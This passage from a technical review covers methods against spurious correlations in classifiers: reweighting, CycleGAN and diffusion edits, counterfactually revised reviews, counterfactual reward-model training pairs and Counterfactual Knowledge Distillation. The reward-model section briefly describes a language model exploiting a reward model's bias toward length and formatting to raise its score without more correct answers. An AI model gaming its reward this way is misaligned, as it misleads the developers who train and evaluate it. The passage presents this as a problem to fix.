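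The three reweighting methods probably failed for different reasons. In most runs, ERM classified at least 93 percent of the images correctly when a single confounder was reversed, because the other three confounders outweighed it. JTT's first model would then make few errors, so it would supply few useful examples to reweight. Group DRO could only use groups that occur in the training set, and its WGA ranged from 0.8 to 50.1 percent across runs.

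The remaining explanation for DFR's result is the network's representation. Empty groups cannot explain it, because Alavi fitted DFR's last layer on validation images redrawn with random confounders, which made their combinations balanced. The confounders alone had let the network fit nearly all of its training data, and it had learned very little about cats and dogs. When an image showed an animal of the other class but all confounders still agreed with the original label, the ERM network never predicted the class of the animal shown.

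Retraining only the last layer on exact edits points to the same cause. WGA was 19.0 percent, compared with 71.3 when the whole network learned from the edits. This variant started from ERM's last layer and used training images, whereas DFR fitted a new layer on held-out images, which may explain why DFR reached 43.6 percent. Results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 16.9 points for the edits and 7.2 for DFR. On the watermarked Waterbirds images, with a network pretrained on ImageNet, retraining only the last layer on edits reached 95.7 percent. The success of last-layer retraining therefore depends less on the number of confounders than on whether the network has learned the core feature.

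The additive rule explains why partial coverage helped so little. An accuracy of 73 percent corresponds to a weight of about 1 for the core feature, the animal, compared with 2.94 for a confounder that agrees 95 percent of the time, so any single uncovered confounder can outweigh the animal. Alavi trained networks with all 16 choices of coverage, and the mean WGA was as follows.

| Confounders covered | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
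|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean WGA (%) | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 6.3 | 70.9 |

The individual groups behaved largely as predicted. Accuracy on a group fell by 32.7 points on average when the edits covered a confounder that agreed with the label but did not cover another that was reversed. Of the statistically significant changes, 97.6 percent had the predicted sign. Adding up the measured effects of single reversals predicted accuracy on groups with several reversals to within 1 point on average, although the largest error was 16 points. The network's output was therefore close to additive, at least for these four confounders.

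One of the rule's predictions failed. Covering a confounder should not affect a group whose reversed confounders are all already covered, but such groups lost 8.5 points on average. Most of the loss came when the last confounder was covered and accuracy on all groups fell to the level the model can reach from the animal alone. The rule applies to images in which the core feature is clear, but many of these animals are hard to recognise, and the model had been relying on the agreeing confounders to classify them correctly.

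Alavi's editing procedure had an information advantage over reweighting because it chose from a ready-made list that included an exact edit for each of the four confounders. Nobody would have such a list for ordinary photographs. Alavi also adjusted the strength of two confounders after preliminary runs to obtain a stable order of importance, and tried only a few settings for the reweighting methods. The experiment is good evidence that reweighting can fail when the training set lacks the critical combinations and the network hasn't learned the core feature. It is weaker evidence of how large the advantage of edits would be in practice.

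Another test added four confounders but trained the network to ignore only the original four. Accuracy on groups in which only the new ones were reversed fell by 42.4 points on average, so learning to ignore some confounders did not teach the network to ignore others. The added confounders were also hard to detect, because when all eight pointed to the same class, changing one rarely altered the prediction. In three of five runs, a search for edits that alter predictions found none. Measuring the change in class scores instead revealed all eight confounders.

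## Generating or collecting the missing examples

Alavi's program could redraw any training image with any combination of confounders. No such program exists for ordinary photographs, so anyone who wants more examples in a small or empty group has to edit existing images, generate new ones or collect them.

New examples add variation that reweighting cannot. The Waterbirds training set has 56 images of waterbirds on land and 1,057 of waterbirds on water. To give both groups the same total weight, a reweighting method counts each of the 56 images about 19 times, but the classifier still sees only 56 birds and can memorise them. If a method instead puts the 1,057 waterbirds on water in front of land backgrounds, the smaller group gains 1,057 images that are as hard to memorise as the originals. The same procedure can fill a group that has no examples, where no weight would help. The added variety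 must come from the other groups or from the image generator's training data.

### Two kinds of edit

An edit can change the confounder and keep the label, or change both the core feature and the label. Suppose a photograph of a gull over the ocean is labeled "waterbird". Replacing the ocean with a bamboo forest keeps that label and moves the image to the smallest group, waterbirds on land. Replacing the gull with a sparrow requires changing the label to "landbird" and moves the image to the other minority group, landbirds on water.

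Replacing the background and replacing the bird both weaken the link between water and "waterbird", but they require different knowledge. Replacing the background requires knowing that it is the confounder, while replacing the bird requires knowing only what the classes mean and where the bird is in the image. Either kind of knowledge can serve as the outside information that, as Lin and colleagues proved, inputs and class labels cannot supply.

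The edits also differ in how many confounders they address. Suppose every training image gets a copy with the core feature and the label reversed and everything else unchanged. A confounder that agreed with the label in the original disagrees with it in the copy, and vice versa, so across originals and copies every confounder agrees with the label exactly half the time and drops out of Alavi's additive rule. In the earlier example with a background and a watermark, randomising the backgrounds leaves the watermark's influence in place, whereas replacing the birds removes both influences, even if nobody has noticed the watermark.

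This advantage depends on the edit changing only the core feature. If repainting the gull also turns the water around it into grass, the background changes with the label and still predicts it. A background edit can also accidentally turn the gull into a sparrow. The result is a false accept, meaning that the example keeps its old label even though the edit changed the core feature. An edit to the bird can instead leave the gull intact, which produces a gull labeled "landbird". Methods therefore need some way to check their edits, such as the teacher in Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation.

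### CAMEL: translating images between groups

*Model Patching* (Goel, Gu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CAMEL (CycleGAN Augmented Model Patching), an early method that changes the confounder and keeps the label. CAMEL learns the edit from examples instead of using one designed by hand.

1. For each class, train a CycleGAN on images from its two groups. One network turns waterbirds on water into waterbirds on land and another does the reverse, while two further networks try to tell the results from real images. A penalty requires that translating an image there and back restores the original, so the method needs no matching pairs of photographs.
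2. Translate every training image into every group of its class.
3. Train the classifier on the original and translated images. The loss takes the worst group within each class, averages over the classes and adds λ times a consistency penalty.

The consistency penalty discourages the classifier from changing its answer when only the group changes. Let x̃_z be the version of image x in group z, let k be the number of groups in the class, and let m be the mean of the classifier's outputs f(x̃_z). The penalty averages two terms,

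L_s = (1/k) Σ_z KL(f(x̃_z) ‖ m) and L_t = KL(f(x) ‖ m),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the classifier gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.9 for the version on water and 0.3 for the version on land, the mean is 0.6 and L_s is 0.205. If both probabilities are 0.3, L_s is zero although both answers are wrong, so the penalty works only together with the classification loss. The other term, L_t, ties the outputs to that for the real image and limits the influence of artefacts.

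CAMEL needs group labels for all training images, and Goel and colleagues also chose its settings by WGA on validation data. It does not filter individual images, although the researchers inspected samples by eye to choose a generator for CelebA. The table gives WGA in percent.

| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | CAMEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.7 | 83.8 | 89.1 |
| CelebA with most non-blond women removed | 62.2 | 82.2 | 83.9 |
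| Handwritten digits, some with a zigzag | 71.5 | 93.3 | 97.8 |
| Skin lesions (ISIC) | 65.6 | 65.0 | 77.5 |

Group DRO scores lower on Waterbirds here than in other studies. One likely reason is that Goel and colleagues kept the full background, while the usual preparation crops part of it.

The generated images alone account for little of the improvement. ERM trained on them without the special loss reached a WGA of only 76.9 percent on Waterbirds. In a separate test that kept the loss but replaced the translations with ordinary augmentations such as rotations and colour changes, WGA reached 88.5 percent at the best λ, compared with 89.1 for CAMEL. The translations did cut the largest accuracy gap between groups of the same class from 6.5 to 3.1 points, and combining both kinds of augmentation raised WGA to 90.6 percent.

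Small groups also limit CAMEL, because its CycleGAN has to learn what a waterbird on land looks like from the same 56 images. CAMEL cannot fill an empty group, such as the malignant lesions with a patch in the ISIC data, so Goel and colleagues translated only the benign images in that dataset. Accuracy on malignant lesions still rose from 65.6 to 78.9 percent.

### Diffusion Driven Balancing: repainting the bird

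*Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation* (Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar, 2025) presents Diffusion Driven Balancing (DDB), which changes the core feature and the label. DDB uses Stable Diffusion, a pretrained model that generates images by removing noise step by step, guided by a text prompt.

1. For each class, use 20 to 40 images to learn a new word for the text encoder, so that a prompt containing it makes Stable Diffusion paint the right kind of bird.
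2. Select the training images of each class with the lowest loss under an ERM model, and treat them as the majority group.
3. Outline the bird in each image with LangSAM, a segmentation model that finds whatever object a short text names. The outline gives a mask M, which is 1 on the bird and 0 elsewhere.
4. Repaint the masked region with the other class's word in the prompt, and give the image the other class's label.
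5. Discard edits that fail the filter, and retrain the ERM model on the original and remaining edited images, with extra weight on the edited ones.

To repaint only the bird, the method adds noise only inside the mask:

z_t = (1 − M) ⊙ z₀ + M ⊙ (√ᾱ_t z₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε).

Here z₀ is the compressed representation of the image, ε is random noise, ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication, and ᾱ_t falls towards zero as the noise increases. Outside the mask, the noise term is zero and the background is unchanged. DDB can therefore fill an empty group, as long as the other class contains images with the required background.

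The filter has two conditions. First, the ERM model's probability for the old class must be lower than its average over the training images of that class. A repainted image that leaves the model as confident as before probably still shows the old bird. The other condition sets a minimum for the attribution score

ρ = Σ_{k∈M} (x′_k − x_k) ∫₀¹ ∂f_new(x + α(x′ − x))/∂x′_k dα,

where x is the original image, x′ the edited one and f_new the model's score for the new class. The integral measures how much each changed pixel contributed to the change in the score. Summed over all pixels, these contributions equal the total change, so if nothing outside the mask has changed, ρ is simply the rise in the new class's score.

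Both conditions use the confounded model to evaluate images. If that model relied only on the background, a perfectly repainted waterbird on land would leave its output unchanged, and the filter would discard the kind of image missing from the training set. The filter can work because ERM networks usually respond to the bird as well, as Kirichenko and colleagues found.

On Waterbirds, Yazdan Parast and colleagues repainted 1,300 landbirds as waterbirds, and the filter removed 531 of the new images. Almost all of the remaining 769 showed waterbirds on land, a group that previously had 56 examples. Filtering raised worst-group accuracy from 91.3 to 93.0 percent on Waterbirds and from 81.7 to 85.8 percent on CelebA. Filtering matters most when the core feature is hard to find. In MetaShift, a dataset of cats and dogs in different surroundings, the filter removed about 75 percent of the dogs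 repainted as cats, because many of the dogs were tiny or missing from the original images.

DDB needs no group labels for training images, but it uses them on the validation set to tune its settings, and it can also use them to choose the images it learns the new words from. The result on Waterbirds depends on how many images DDB uses to learn each word. With 30 images, WGA was 93.0 percent, but with 10, 20 or 40 it was between 89.9 and 90.5. The published standard deviation of 0.1 points covers only repeated retraining, so it understates the uncertainty.

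Selecting the majority group by low loss also works less well on CelebA, where non-blond men and women are about equally common. Of the 12,000 non-blond people selected for editing, 5,125 were women. Giving them blond hair adds blond women, who are already plentiful, instead of blond men. When Yazdan Parast and colleagues used group labels to control how many images they added to each group, WGA rose to as much as 87.1 percent. Besides the association between blond hair and gender, the core edits weakened a second one in CelebA, where blond hair tends to be long and wavy, because men who became blond kept their short, straight hair.

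### SAGE: generating images for sparse clusters

Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026) use SAGE (Subpopulation-Aware Generative Enhancement) to generate whole images instead of editing existing ones. The method needs class labels but no group labels, even for tuning. They assume that images with the same confounder resemble each other, so rare clusters should include the minority groups.

1. Represent each training image with CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and cluster the images within each class. The clustering algorithm, affinity propagation, chooses the number of clusters itself.
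2. Add a new word t_k to Stable Diffusion's vocabulary for each cluster. Fine-tune the model so that a prompt with the class name and t_k reproduces images like those in the cluster.
3. Merge clusters of the same class if their words have become very similar.
4. Generate as many images as the training set contains, drawing rare clusters more often, and train a classifier by ERM on the real and generated images.
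5. Generate a second, smaller set with the same number of images from each merged cluster, and use it as the reweighting set for DFR.

The probability of drawing word t_k from merged cluster G is

P(t_k) = (1/|G|) · N(G)⁻¹ / Σ_{G′} N(G′)⁻¹,

where N(G) is the number of training images in G and |G| is the number of words it contains. Suppose there are three merged clusters with 500, 100 and 25 images. The inverses are 0.002, 0.01 and 0.04, so the smallest cluster receives 77 percent of the generated images. If the clustering had split it into parts of 12 and 13 images and nobody had merged them, the two parts together would receive 93 percent. Merging prevents accidental splits from attracting even more images.

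On Waterbirds, two of the clusters had only 25 training images each and showed birds on the unusual background. Luo and colleagues also measured the clusters' purity, the share of images that have their cluster's most common confounder value. It was 93.7 percent on Waterbirds, 98.2 percent on CelebA and 72.5 percent on MetaShift. By comparison, a single cluster per class would have a purity of 86 percent on Waterbirds, 58 percent on CelebA and 63 percent on MetaShift. The clusters therefore track the confounder very well on CelebA and only partly on the other two datasets.

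Most of SAGE's improvement comes from the generated reweighting set. The next table separates the two uses of generated images and gives WGA in percent.

| Training and last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM on real images | 73.2 | 44.6 | 64.2 |
| ERM on real images and untargeted Stable Diffusion images | 70.5 | 44.1 | 65.6 |
| ERM on real images and SAGE images | 77.5 | 49.8 | 70.3 |
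| ERM on real images, last layer retrained on SAGE images | 88.6 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
| Both uses of SAGE images | 89.5 | 85.7 | 79.1 |

The fourth row shows the result for the best of three reweighting set sizes. On Waterbirds, the other two sizes gave 84.1 and 85.9 percent. The rule for merging clusters also has a setting that differs between datasets, and Luo and colleagues give no procedure for choosing it without group labels. They also don't describe a filter for the generated images.

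The table below compares published worst-group accuracies. DaC combines parts of images from different classes. MaskTune hides the regions a model relies on most and continues training, and DISC searches for concepts with an unstable link to the label. ASPIRE uses language models and image editing to remove confounders, and Clustered DreamBooth tunes a generator for each cluster within known groups.

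| Method | Group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFR | validation set, for training | 92.9 | 88.3 | 72.8 |
| DaC | validation set, for tuning | 92.3 | 81.9 | 78.3 |
| DDB | validation set, mainly for tuning | 93.0 | 85.8 | 81.2 |
| Clustered DreamBooth | yes | 88.1 | 84.1 | not given |
| MaskTune | none | 86.4 | 78.0 | 66.3 |
| DISC | none | 88.7 | not given | 73.5 |
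| ASPIRE with ERM | none | 78.7 | 50.5 | not given |
| SAGE | none | 89.5 | 85.7 | 79.1 |

Luo and colleagues claim the highest WGA on MetaShift among the methods they list, but their comparison omits DDB, which reached 81.2 percent using validation group labels. The table also omits DPE. Without group labels, DPE did slightly better than SAGE on Waterbirds and worse on CelebA, although it had the advantage of a real validation set.

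Unlike the other benchmarks, MetaShift has no training examples from its test groups. The training images show cats on sofas and beds and dogs with benches and bikes, while every test image shows a shelf. DDB puts cats next to bikes and dogs on sofas, which makes the surroundings a less useful cue in general, but neither it nor SAGE adds shelves. SAGE clusters each class separately, so it cannot describe a combination that never occurs in the class, and its gain on MetaShift must come from rebalancing the variation that already exists.

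### Revised sentences

In text, people can make the edits themselves. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked crowd workers to make positive film reviews negative and negative ones positive, while keeping the text coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. This is a core edit, so the label changes too. The researchers checked every revised review by hand and rejected about 2 percent.

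The next table gives accuracy in percent on original and revised reviews. BERT is a pretrained language model, and the Bi-LSTM is a smaller network without such pretraining.

| Training reviews | Bi-LSTM, original | Bi-LSTM, revised | BERT, original | BERT, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 79.3 | 55.7 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 3,400 original | 80.4 | 59.6 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 1,700 original and 1,700 revised | 81.5 | 92.0 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
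| 19,000 original | 86.3 | 68.0 | 93.2 | 88.3 |

Adding 1,700 revised reviews helped both models on revised reviews more than adding ten times as many originals did. The reason can be seen in a linear model, which treated "horror" as a sign of a negative review and "romantic" as a sign of a positive one when trained only on original reviews. The workers had no reason to edit these words, so each appeared with both labels in the combined data and lost its influence. Nobody had to list the words in advance, which is the practical benefit of the symmetry described above.

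The revised test reviews came from the same editing process as the training revisions, so a model could have learned the workers' style. BERT could tell original from revised reviews 77 percent of the time. Tests on text from other sources are therefore better evidence. With equal amounts of training data, BERT was more accurate when trained on a mix of original and revised reviews than on originals alone for Amazon reviews (85.1 against 80.0 percent), Twitter messages (82.9 against 79.3) and Yelp reviews (89.4 against 85.3).

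Kaushik and colleagues also had workers revise sentence pairs like those in MultiNLI. In the original data, a model given only the second sentence predicts the label correctly 69 percent of the time. The revisions pair the same second sentence with different first sentences and different labels, so the second sentence alone no longer predicts the label.

Language models can now write such revisions. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) uses a model that makes looser edits than human workers do, and in some settings training on these edits improved sentiment classification more than training on human revisions did. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) finds word pairs in the second sentence that are strongly associated with one label, then has a language model rewrite the first sentence so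 that the label changes but the word pair stays.

### Counterfactual answers for reward models

Developers train language models using scores from a reward model, which learns from pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. Long or neatly formatted answers often win these comparisons, so the reward model can learn to favour length and formatting over correctness. The language model can then exploit this preference to get higher scores without giving more correct answers.

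*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh et al., 2025) adds two kinds of training pair. For the first, a language model lists qualities that matter for the question, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one of them. The better version is labeled as preferred. The second kind consists of two existing answers attached to an unrelated question and labeled a tie. Neither answer is relevant to the new question, so a difference in length or formatting should not affect the score.

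With Δ as the difference between the two scores and σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)), the loss on an ordinary pair is −ln σ(Δ), which falls as the better answer gains a larger lead. The loss on a tie is

−½ [ln σ(Δ) + ln σ(−Δ)].

It is smallest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2.

The tied pairs compensate for a weakness of core edits. Srivastava and colleagues prove, in an idealised linear setting, that when the edits change one core quality at a time, the error grows only logarithmically with the number of confounders. The proof assumes that the confounders do not change with the core quality. Real rewrites violate this assumption, for instance when a clearer answer is also longer. Reusing the rewritten pairs under an unrelated question teaches the model that the extra length has no value in itself. In the experiments by Srivastava and colleagues, every version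 with tied pairs was more robust than the version without them.

Crome, an augmentation method, raised one nine-billion-parameter model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 81.2 to 87.8 percent. RRM, an earlier augmentation method, reached 82.5 percent. Crome's largest gains were on safety and reasoning, but it did worse than RRM on difficult chat comparisons in three of six set-ups. On a second test that rewords the inputs or adds irrelevant text, Crome's accuracy was 19.8 percent lower than on RewardBench, compared with 21.5 percent for RRM, so much of its lead on the altered inputs reflects higher accuracy in general. Crome's filter keeps only added pairs that a baseline reward model gets wrong or is unsure about. These pairs are informative, but the filter would also tend to keep wrongly labelled ones, so the separate check on the rewrites is important.

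*DynaCF* (2026) takes the opposite approach for reward models by changing surface cues while keeping the content. It uses fixed substitution rules instead of letting a language model rewrite freely, and in mathematics and code it accepts an edit only if key elements such as numbers remain intact. These checks reduce the risk of wrongly accepting an edit, but the rules can vary only the cues that someone has thought of.

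### Collecting real examples

The alternative is to collect more real examples of the missing kind. A real photograph of a duck in a forest has no editing artefacts, and a person can label it directly. The main difficulty is finding one. In the Waterbirds training set, one image in 86 shows a waterbird on land, so at that rate, finding 100 more would require about 8,600 new images. Finding 100 more blond men at CelebA's proportions would require about 11,700.

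Someone who knows the confounder can avoid most of this work by searching directly for the missing combination. In some fields, they can even set the confounder when recording the data. A clinic could photograph each malignant lesion with and without a coloured patch, and a laboratory could scan the same tissue on two machines. This would produce pairs of images that share a label but differ in the confounder, without a generator.

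If nobody knows the confounder, the signals that stand in for group labels can narrow the search. On Waterbirds, checking the images in JTT's error set finds waterbirds on land about 16 times faster than checking images at random, but on MultiNLI the gain is only about twofold. Finding errors requires class labels, whereas the disagreement measure in SELF can rank unlabelled examples. A person could also look at a few images from each of SAGE's clusters, of which Waterbirds has 39 after merging, recognise the rare backgrounds and search for more.

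Kaushik and colleagues paid workers $0.65 for each review they revised, which took about five minutes. The whole study cost $10,778.14, or about 94 cents for each of the 11,504 revised examples in the final datasets. For comparison, DDB needed about an hour on one high-end GPU to generate and filter its Waterbirds images. Specialist data can cost far more than film reviews, because a rare combination may require new patients and an expert diagnosis.

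Collecting a small, targeted set of examples can still be worthwhile if the network has already learned good features, as in LaBonte and colleagues' experiments on CelebA. Untargeted collection is much less efficient. In Kaushik and colleagues' experiments with sentence pairs, BERT trained on 500,000 original pairs correctly classified 54.3 percent of the pairs with a revised first sentence. BERT trained on 8,300 pairs, most of them revisions, correctly classified 64.6 percent.

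Collecting real examples may introduce new confounders. If all the new photos of ducks on land come from one city park, the model can learn to use the park's lawns and benches as a cue for "waterbird". Collection also becomes impractical when each example has to break several spurious correlations at once.

Luo and colleagues directly compared real and generated images as the reweighting set for the last layer. On Waterbirds, 532 real images gave a WGA of 89.7 percent and 468 generated images gave 88.6 percent. On CelebA, generated images gave 82.6 percent and real images 62.8 percent, but this version of DFR lacked the L1 penalty and the averaging over several draws. The original DFR, which uses both, had a higher WGA with real images than either of these CelebA figures.

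## Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) edits an image until the classifier's prediction changes, whereas background swaps, repainted birds and revised reviews all start with a decision about what to change. A person or another model then judges whether the true class has changed too. If it has not, the edit has exposed a confounder, and the edited image can be used as a training example in which that confounder does not match the label.

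The method grew out of a failed attempt to explain a network's predictions with heatmaps. In *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*, Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023) examined a network that finds and classifies ovarian follicles in rat tissue so that they can be counted for toxicity tests. The heatmaps gave no sign that the network used the layers of granulosa cells that distinguish growing follicles from primordial ones, but they did not show what it used instead. The researchers then trained a classifier on cut-out follicles and edited the images until its prediction changed. The edits made primordial follicles larger without adding cells, which pointed to size as the confounder.

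### One blond woman, step by step

CFKD needs a trained classifier, a set of labelled images, a teacher and a counterfactual explainer, which is a program that edits an image until the classifier predicts a chosen class. One round works as follows.

1. Take an image x with the label y and choose a different class as the target.
2. Let the explainer edit x until the classifier predicts the target class.
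3. Ask the teacher whether the edit changed the core feature. If it did, the edited image is a true counterfactual and gets the target label. Otherwise it is a false counterfactual and keeps the label y.
4. Add the edited images to the training data and retrain the classifier.
5. Measure how often the teacher accepts edits of validation images as true counterfactuals.

After several rounds, the researchers keep the model with the highest acceptance rate.

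*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) extends the method and illustrates it with the hair-colour task from CelebA. Suppose most blond people in the training set are women and most others are men, and the classifier computes the score 2g + h. Here g is +1 for a woman and −1 for a man, h is +1 for blond hair and −1 for other hair, and a positive score means "blond". The table shows what happens to a photograph of a blond woman.

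| Edit | Score | Prediction | True class |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | blond | blond |
| Darker hair | 1 | blond | not blond |
| Male face | −1 | not blond | blond |
| Darker hair and male face | −3 | not blond | not blond |

Darkening the blond woman's hair does not change the prediction, so the smallest edit that does change it gives her a man's face and leaves her hair blond. The teacher still labels the edited image "blond", which adds it to the blond men, the smallest group.

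Suppose retraining reverses the weights, so that the score is g + 2h. Making the face male now lowers the score only to 1, while darkening the hair lowers it to −1, so the explainer darkens the hair and the teacher accepts the result. Bender, Delzer and colleagues saw this shift in real images. Edits for the hair-colour classifier added or removed make-up before the correction and changed the hair afterwards.

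False counterfactuals fall into minority groups because they start from majority images, where the confounder agrees with the label. An edit that reverses the confounder but keeps the core feature creates the disagreement that defines a minority group. With training groups of 392, 8, 8 and 392 images, one such edit per majority image would give groups of 392, 400, 400 and 392. The new images of blond men are also as varied as the images of blond women they came from, at least in everything the edit left unchanged.

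In the last row of the table, an edit changes hair and face together and turns a blond woman into a dark-haired man, who belongs to the other majority group. This is a true counterfactual, but adding it doesn't improve the group balance. Delzer and Bender discard true counterfactuals for this reason, while the 2023 version adds them with their new label. The text of the 2025 paper describes adding every edited image, but its pseudocode adds only the false counterfactuals.

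### Why an empty group is not an obstacle

If the training set contains no blond men, reweighting has no examples of them to upweight. CFKD can still edit images of blond women to look like men, since the explainer can learn what men look like from those with other hair colours. When hair colour and gender coincide in every image, the images alone cannot determine which of them defines the class, as the impossibility result of Lin and colleagues implies. The teacher supplies that information by still labelling the edited person blond.

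Bender, Anders and colleagues tested this case on 16,000 CelebA faces, half of them blond. They made three versions of the dataset, adding a copyright tag, a change in brightness or a change in colour as the confounder. When the confounder agreed with the label in every image, uncorrected classifiers had an accuracy as low as 50 percent on balanced test images. CFKD raised accuracy towards the 91 percent reached by a classifier trained on balanced data. In the 2025 experiments, CFKD also still worked under full correlation on a synthetic dataset and on the smiling faces with a watermark.

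The explainer's image generator was trained on the same confounded data, so the explainer has to produce a combination that is absent from that data. If the generator had learned that only women are blond, giving a face male features might also darken the hair, which would put the image in the other majority group.

CFKD's results are weaker on tissue images. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) used Camelyon17 images to imitate a case where all tumours come from one hospital and all healthy tissue from another. CFKD removed 22 percent of the classifier's errors there, compared with 70 percent on the smiling faces.

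### How the explainer finds an edit

Shifting every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the class score usually produces an adversarial example, in which noise too faint to see changes the prediction. A teacher learns nothing about the confounder from such an image. The 2023 version avoided this problem by using a normalising flow, a network that translates images into numerical codes and back, and editing the code instead of the pixels. It also kept editing past the decision boundary until the classifier gave the target class a probability of 0.8, because retraining on images right at the boundary would hardly change the classifier.

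The 2025 version uses the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), which Bender, Herrmann and colleagues developed. At each step it updates the current image z by

z ← z − γ ∇(f̂ ∘ d ∘ … ∘ d)(z + ε),

where γ is the step size, ε is random noise, d is one denoising step of a diffusion model and f̂ is a smoothed copy of the classifier. The search stops when the original classifier's score for the old class falls below a threshold. Four mechanisms shape the edit.

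- The diffusion model keeps the image realistic. The gradient passes through the denoising steps, which suppress changes that do not lead to a plausible picture.
- The smoothed copy steers the search towards features that matter broadly. A classifier's score can have small dips even among realistic images, and a search can get stuck in them. SCE trains f̂ to imitate the classifier on blended and adversarially altered images, which flattens the dips.
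- A penalty on the total pixel change keeps the edit sparse. After every step, SCE also restores the original pixels in part of the image.
- A lock makes successive edits of the same image differ. If the first edit removed a person's bow tie, the next one has to leave the bow tie in place and change something else, such as the hat.

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues switched off each mechanism in turn on Square, the synthetic dataset that Delzer and Bender call Squares. The second column of the table gives the percentage of images for which the explainer changed the network's prediction. The third gives the percentage of those edits that also changed the prediction of a second network trained to imitate the first, a test that adversarial examples tend to fail.

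| Explainer | Prediction changed | Also changed for the second network | Diversity | Errors removed by CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCE | 100.0 | 96.1 | 95.5 | 93.4 |
| Without diffusion model | 48.5 | 41.4 | 74.8 | 32.8 |
| Without smoothing | 2.0 | 50.0 | 37.0 | 0.0 |
| Without sparsity | 100.0 | 93.6 | 6.5 | 68.7 |
| Without lock | 98.0 | 89.0 | 7.4 | 89.9 |

Without smoothing, the search almost never succeeded. The drop without sparsity is consistent with the blond woman example, because an edit that changes both features only moves an image from one majority group to the other. Removing the lock made the edits far less diverse, but CFKD dropped by only 3.5 points. Square has a single confounder, so there is little left to find with a second, different edit.

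CFKD often brought no benefit with an older explainer in place of SCE. Bender, Delzer and colleagues compared SCE with three other explainers that also use diffusion models, and measured average group accuracy (AGA) in percent.

| Dataset | No correction | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 51.1 | 51.1 | 51.1 | 88.1 | 94.5 |
| Smiling | 51.4 | 79.4 | 62.1 | 60.6 | 79.6 |
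| Camelyon17 | 55.3 | 55.3 | 48.4 | 50.8 | 78.7 |

SCE was the only explainer that helped on all three datasets, although ACE matched it on the smiling faces. In the SCE paper, however, CFKD removed 70 percent of the errors with SCE and 38 percent with ACE on the same kind of faces. The choice of explainer matters, but how much seems to vary with the set-up.

### Teachers

For each pair of images, the teacher judges whether the true class has changed. A pathologist can do this without knowing anything about machine learning or suspecting a particular confounder. In the simplest version, a person sees the original and the edited image in a web interface and clicks one of two buttons.

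A second interface saves effort by grouping similar edits. It represents each edit as the difference between the two images' codes, plots these differences on a two-dimensional map and lets the expert draw boxes around clusters of invalid edits. Bender, Anders and colleagues call this interface the SpRAy teacher, after the method for clustering heatmaps. It saves effort only if the map separates valid from invalid edits.

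For large experiments, the researchers replace the person with an oracle, a network trained on data without the correlation. If the oracle and the classifier predict the same class for the edited image, the edit counts as a true counterfactual. Another automatic teacher uses a mask with +1 for pixels that belong to the core feature and −1 for all others. It multiplies each absolute pixel change by its mask value and adds up the results. If an edit changes the core feature, a small square, by 30 units in total and the background by 200, the sum is −170, which shows that the edit mainly changed the background.

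Bender, Delzer and colleagues compared the teachers on Square with a correlation of 0.6, using one round of CFKD. The oracle, human and mask teachers all improved the classifier, the oracle most. A teacher that answered at random reduced it to chance level, so the edited images help only when they are labelled correctly. In the earlier CelebA experiment with changed brightness, the oracle, a human and the SpRAy teacher gave similar results.

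These comparisons used tasks in which the class is easy to see. The evidence for an expert teacher on a hard task is one demonstration with follicles, in which a person judged 100 edits in each of three rounds. Afterwards, the edits changed the granulosa cells instead of the size, but the researchers could not measure the improvement because they had no balanced test data.

### Feedback accuracy

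CFKD has no group labels with which to choose among its rounds, and ordinary validation accuracy rewards reliance on the confounder. The method uses feedback accuracy instead,

ACC_feedback = N_correct / N_total,

where N_total is the number of edited validation images and N_correct is the number that the teacher accepts as true counterfactuals. In the example, the edit of the blond woman counts as wrong under the first classifier and as correct under the second.

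In the CelebA experiment with changed brightness and full correlation, feedback accuracy moved in the same direction as accuracy on balanced test images, while validation accuracy moved in the opposite direction. On a set of colorectal tissue images confounded by stain strength, feedback accuracy peaked in the same round as test accuracy, but validation accuracy did not.

Feedback accuracy covers only the features the explainer changes. A classifier could reach 100 percent and still rely on a confounder that never appears in the edits, for example because the generator cannot render it. The teacher's mistakes also directly affect the score, so a careless teacher corrupts both the training labels and model selection.

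### The comparison with reweighting

For their main experiment, Bender, Delzer and colleagues used 1,000 images from each of four datasets, with a correlation of 0.96 between confounder and label. When both classes and both confounder values are equally common, the confounder and label agree in 98 percent of the images. These four datasets are therefore of the same kind as the symmetric ones in the later study by Delzer and Bender. The fifth dataset, Follicles, keeps its natural proportions.

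The table gives AGA in percent. DiffAug varies training images with a diffusion model without taking the classifier into account. DFR appears twice because the two studies report different results for it.

| Dataset | No correction | DiffAug | DFR, 2025 study | DFR, 2026 study | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 51.1 | 54.9 | 52.1 | 52.1 | 78.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling | 51.3 | 63.1 | 53.0 | 57.5 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
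| Blond | 72.7 | 72.7 | 77.5 | 73.1 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Camelyon17 | 55.3 | 55.3 | 71.9 | 63.2 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
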